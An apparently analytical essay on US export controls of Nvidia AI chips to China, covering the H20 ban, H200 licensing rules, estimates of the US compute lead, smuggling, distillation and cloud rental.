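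IFP based its case for blocking the H20 on the ban on exports for supercomputers in China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion of H20s, or 1.33 million chips at about $12,000 each. IFP rated the chip at 74 teraflops (trillion operations a second), so 2,703 of them would reach the rule's limit of 200 petaflops (200,000 teraflops). To comply, the buyers would have had to split the order among 494 separate clusters. AI companies rarely split up their chips like this, because closely linked chips train large models more efficiently.

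The 74-teraflop figure is disputable because it applies to TF32, an AI calculation format that uses only 19 bits per number, whereas the legal limit refers to 32-bit operations. Nvidia lists the H20 at 44 teraflops for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic (FP32). IFP did not publish a cluster count using the FP32 figure, but recalculating with it gives about 4,550 chips per supercomputer and 294 clusters for the whole order. That is still an implausible number of separate sites, so BIS had good reason to intervene under either figure.

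The rule also requires the cluster to fit within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP estimated that 2,703 chips, in 85 racks with aisles between them, would take up about 15,300 cubic feet. With the same layout, 4,550 chips would need roughly 25,400.

The choice of format matters more for IFP's claims about past breaches. IFP thought Tencent had probably exceeded the limit when it trained its Hunyuan-Large model. The main text says training would have taken four to nine months on a cluster below the limit, but a footnote gives 67 to 151 days, which fits the 44-teraflop figure. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, trained a model of similar size in under two months. The case against Tencent is circumstantial because the company never disclosed its training time, and the evidence that it used H20s comes from an outside analysis and a Tencent software repository whose instructions cover only fine-tuning,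 the later adjustment of a trained model.

IFP also thought DeepSeek had probably broken the rule with its 2,048 H800s. But each chip performs about 67 teraflops in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so together they would total only 137 petaflops.

BIS did not have to prove either breach to stop the new order. Under the export rules, an exporter "knows" about a prohibited use if it is aware that the use is highly probable. Once BIS sends the exporter an "is informed" letter, the exporter's knowledge is no longer in question.

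### A rule for inference chips

A letter to Nvidia would stop sales of only one product, so IFP also proposed a general rule. BIS already controlled high-bandwidth memory sold separately, but not the same memory attached to a finished chip. IFP suggested restricting any data-centre chip packaged with memory that BIS would control if sold separately. Alternatively, BIS could add a memory bandwidth threshold to its existing ones for speed and density. This version would be easier to update. In its March 2025 response to the White House, IFP had suggested a threshold of 2 terabytes a second.

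The limit of 2 terabytes a second is hard to justify by comparing individual chips. Adamson and colleagues put the bandwidth of Huawei's Ascend 910C, China's best chip in 2025, at 3.2 terabytes a second, so the limit would have barred Nvidia from selling China a chip with much less bandwidth than Huawei's own. IFP defended the limit by arguing that Huawei could not make enough 910Cs. US regulations count a foreign product as a substitute only if it is available in sufficient quantities, and IFP expected Huawei's stockpiled parts to yield only about a million 910Cs. BIS would have to reconsider the limit if Huawei's output grew.

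### From the H20 ban to H200 licences

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia in a letter that H20 exports to China needed a licence, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer. IFP published its paper on 15 April, and Nvidia disclosed the licence requirement shortly afterwards. The government's reasoning matched IFP's, but the paper cannot have prompted the letter.

In July the administration reversed course and said it would grant the licences. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, cited IFP's paper in a letter objecting to the decision. Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20, ostensibly to promote domestic chips, according to Adamson and colleagues.

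President Trump suggested in August that he might allow sales to China of a Blackwell chip with 30% to 50% less performance, but by November he had decided against it. In December, shortly after Khan and colleagues published their report on the H200, the Commerce Department decided to allow sales of that older chip.

BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. It now considers licence applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and 4.8 terabytes a second, but the B30A's expected TPP of 30,000 is too high. BIS adopted IFP's idea of a bandwidth threshold, but set it more than three times as high and used it to make sales possible. The rule also caps a chip's exports to China at half the volume sold to US customers.

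By December 2026 a Chinese company could seek H200s for a data centre in China, while the November rule made it harder to rent large amounts of compute abroad. Exporters needed a licence in both cases. Congress was considering banning Blackwell sales through the annual defence bill.

### How large the compute lead would be

The two later reports estimate how much computing power each country would gain from chips made in 2026. Adamson and colleagues measure the chips in B300-equivalents, based on the processing performance of Nvidia's B300. They expect US companies to produce 6.89 million and Chinese companies 0.167 million. If the US keeps 75% of its companies' output and sells the rest to partner countries, it gets 5.17 million, or 31 times China's total.

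That figure assumes a perfect ban. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024. If these were H100s, they amounted to 37,000 B300-equivalents, or 4% of US production. Adamson and colleagues apply the same 4% to 2026, which gives 276,000 smuggled B300-equivalents and cuts the lead to 11.7. That would be more than seven times the 2024 volume. If smuggling stayed at the 2024 level, the same calculation would give a lead of about 25.

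Their B30A scenarios also depend on whether chip makers can expand production. Sales to China leave US supplies intact if production can expand, but otherwise every chip sold to China is one fewer for the US and its partners.

| Scenario for 2026 | China's total, million B300-equivalents | US lead if output can grow | US lead if output is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | 0.17 | 31 | 31 |
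| Ban, with smuggling | 0.44 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.3 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| China buys 45% of all US companies' planned output | 3.3 | 1.6 | China leads by 1.1 |

The last row is an extreme case, since companies such as Google mostly rent out their chips instead of selling them. The more moderate rows still support the main conclusion, because even if China made twice as many chips as expected, the lead in the 26% scenario would fall only from 4.0 to about 3.5. Export policy affects the result far more than plausible errors in the Huawei estimates do.

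The ratios describe one year's production, however. For AI supercomputing capacity already in place in 2025, the report puts the US lead at only about five to one. The calculation also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, while the H200 and Huawei's chips need at least 8 bits. In their H200 analysis, Khan and colleagues therefore give two estimates of the US lead with no exports or smuggling. The lead is 21-fold if everyone uses 8-bit calculations and 49-fold if US companies make full use of the 4-bit format.

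Unrestricted H200 sales would reduce the lead to between 4.0 and 1.3 in the 8-bit case, and to between 6.7 and 2.1 in the 4-bit case. The report's text labels both ranges 4-bit, but only the higher one fits that label. Its summary gives a combined range of 6.7 to 1.2, where the text's lowest figure is 1.3. None of these scenarios includes a quantity cap like the one BIS later imposed.

The H200 would also be a better substitute for a Blackwell than Nvidia's marketing suggests. Nvidia advertised a 30-fold advantage in inference for its newer systems. Khan and colleagues divide this by 2 for the number format, 3.5 for networking and 2.5 for price, which leaves about 1.7. The networking adjustment is the weakest, because it depends on buyers being able to link H200s in large groups, and Nvidia no longer appears to sell a system that does this. Without such links, Khan and colleagues estimate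 that running typical large models would cost 2.5 to 5 times as much on H200s as on Blackwells. For training, they estimate that an H200 cluster would cost about 50% more than an equally powerful B300 cluster.

### Why compute would matter for security

The security argument starts from the premise that advanced models have dangerous capabilities. IFP noted that the best models could complete 5% of the cyberattacks in one benchmark in late 2023 and a third of them a year later. They had also begun to outperform virologists on a test of practical laboratory skills. Models have improved greatly since, so this premise is stronger than it was in 2025.

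Burga and his co-authors also argue that chips are China's main constraint in AI. China has plenty of engineers, electricity and data, but DeepSeek's chief executive said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". If both premises hold, withholding chips should delay dangerous capabilities in China and limit how widely its government and companies can use them. More compute also lets a country support more AI developers, run more experiments and give each model longer to reason.

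This argument supports a US lead, but a lead would not by itself make American models safe. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), writes that uncertainty about alignment, or whether models will reliably do what people intend, is a reason to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. A lead could give American developers time to slow down and solve such problems, if they chose to use it that way.

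Secure chips could also make it harder to steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone with enough hardware could use to run a copy. They could record how much computation a data centre has done, so that rival governments could check compliance with an agreement to limit large training runs. Both uses need much stronger protection than location checks do, because a government might try to break into chips it owns.

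### Whether sales would slow Huawei

Supporters of exports argue that every Nvidia chip sold in China takes a customer from Huawei, which then has less money to develop its own chips. Adamson and colleagues reply that Huawei already sells all the chips it can make. They expected Chinese memory production in 2026 to be enough for only 275,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, equivalent to 55,000 Nvidia B300s, or less than 1% of US output. They also expect China to reserve part of its market for domestic chips regardless of US policy. If so, American chips would mostly add to China's supply.

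This reply is convincing while Huawei cannot meet demand, but it weakens as Chinese factories improve. Khan and colleagues cite a forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would raise its output of Huawei processors about 2.75-fold during 2026. Their case therefore depends on controlling chipmaking equipment as well as chips. Adamson and colleagues want the US and its allies to stop selling China the older lithography machines that can still make advanced processors.

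Chinese developers might also improve Huawei's software if they had no American chips. Khan and colleagues respond that Beijing has already made DeepSeek work with Huawei, and that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run as a result. This supports their view that Beijing will push developers to work with Huawei whether or not Nvidia sells to China.

### Efficiency and algorithms

A shortage of chips may also push Chinese engineers to use them more efficiently. DeepSeek matched the efficiency of its American competitors in 2025. But greater efficiency multiplies what each chip can do, so a team that gets twice as much from each chip would still achieve more with twice as many. American companies can also copy any methods that Chinese developers publish.

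Better algorithms reduce the lead time that a compute advantage provides. Suppose they cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold each year, and both countries use the same methods. A country with one thirty-first of the compute would be about 37 months behind, and a country with a quarter of it about 15 months behind. If the requirement fell sixfold each year, the delays would shrink to about 23 and 9 months. Export controls therefore seem more likely to delay a capability than to prevent it.

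The best evidence for this objection comes from Anthropic. Kaplan reports that algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. At 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, about 16,000 H100s could do that much computation in 90 days. The 140,000 chips that smugglers reportedly took to China in 2024 would be enough for eight such runs at once. Controls that allow that much smuggling cannot prevent China from training a model on that scale.

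backslashN (2026) concluded in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the figure is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon train dangerous models. A reply pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers "most" of the year's models, so the strongest may have needed more. The concern still applies to Burga's hopes for secure chips, because inspectors would have to watch more data centres if dangerous training runs needed less hardware.

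Researchers need chips to find out which ideas work, as well as to train finished models, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress depends on research labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. Under that formula, a laboratory with the same staff and a tenth of the compute would progress about 35% as fast. The exponents are uncertain, but the example shows how algorithmic progress can depend on chips.

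Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some algorithmic innovations may also bring little or no benefit at small scale but much more as training compute grows. A developer with few chips may therefore gain less from a published idea than a rival with more chips. This is little protection against a Chinese company that can already gather 16,000 H100s.

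Better algorithms do not seem to have reduced Anthropic's demand for hardware. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Part of this pays for serving customers, so the total does not show how much compute research needs. But Burga and his co-authors expect a chip shortage to limit serving customers too.

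### Distillation and rented chips

Chinese developers can also benefit from American chips without owning them. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports that Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model.

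An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that distillation is common, but not how much of China's progress it explains.

Distillation weakens the link between a country's chips and its models' abilities but does not remove it, because the method cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities and still requires computing power. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because one expensive answer can be reused many times, which is most valuable to a company short of compute. Tighter chip controls could therefore encourage more distillation. Chip export rules do not detect or block the accounts that collect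 answers, so American companies would have to do that themselves to prevent distillation.

Renting is a more direct way round the controls, since the customer gets the chips' full performance. Khan and colleagues report that DeepSeek had cloud access to Blackwell chips in 2025, when Nvidia could not sell them to China. Renting does leave the US some leverage, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer, whereas a chip in a Chinese data centre stays there. It may also give American cloud companies business that would otherwise go to Chinese competitors.

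The November 2026 rule uses that leverage only above its limit of about 760 H100s per data centre. A Chinese developer would need to rent from at least 22 data centres just below the limit to assemble 16,000 H100s. The developer could not legally link them into one cluster to train a large model, because the limit applies to the combined total of linked sites. But it could divide inference and small experiments among unconnected sites without losing much efficiency. The rule is likely to restrict large training runs more than the everyday use of models. Burga, Gupta and Fist, however, had wanted to control the H20 because inference had become so important.
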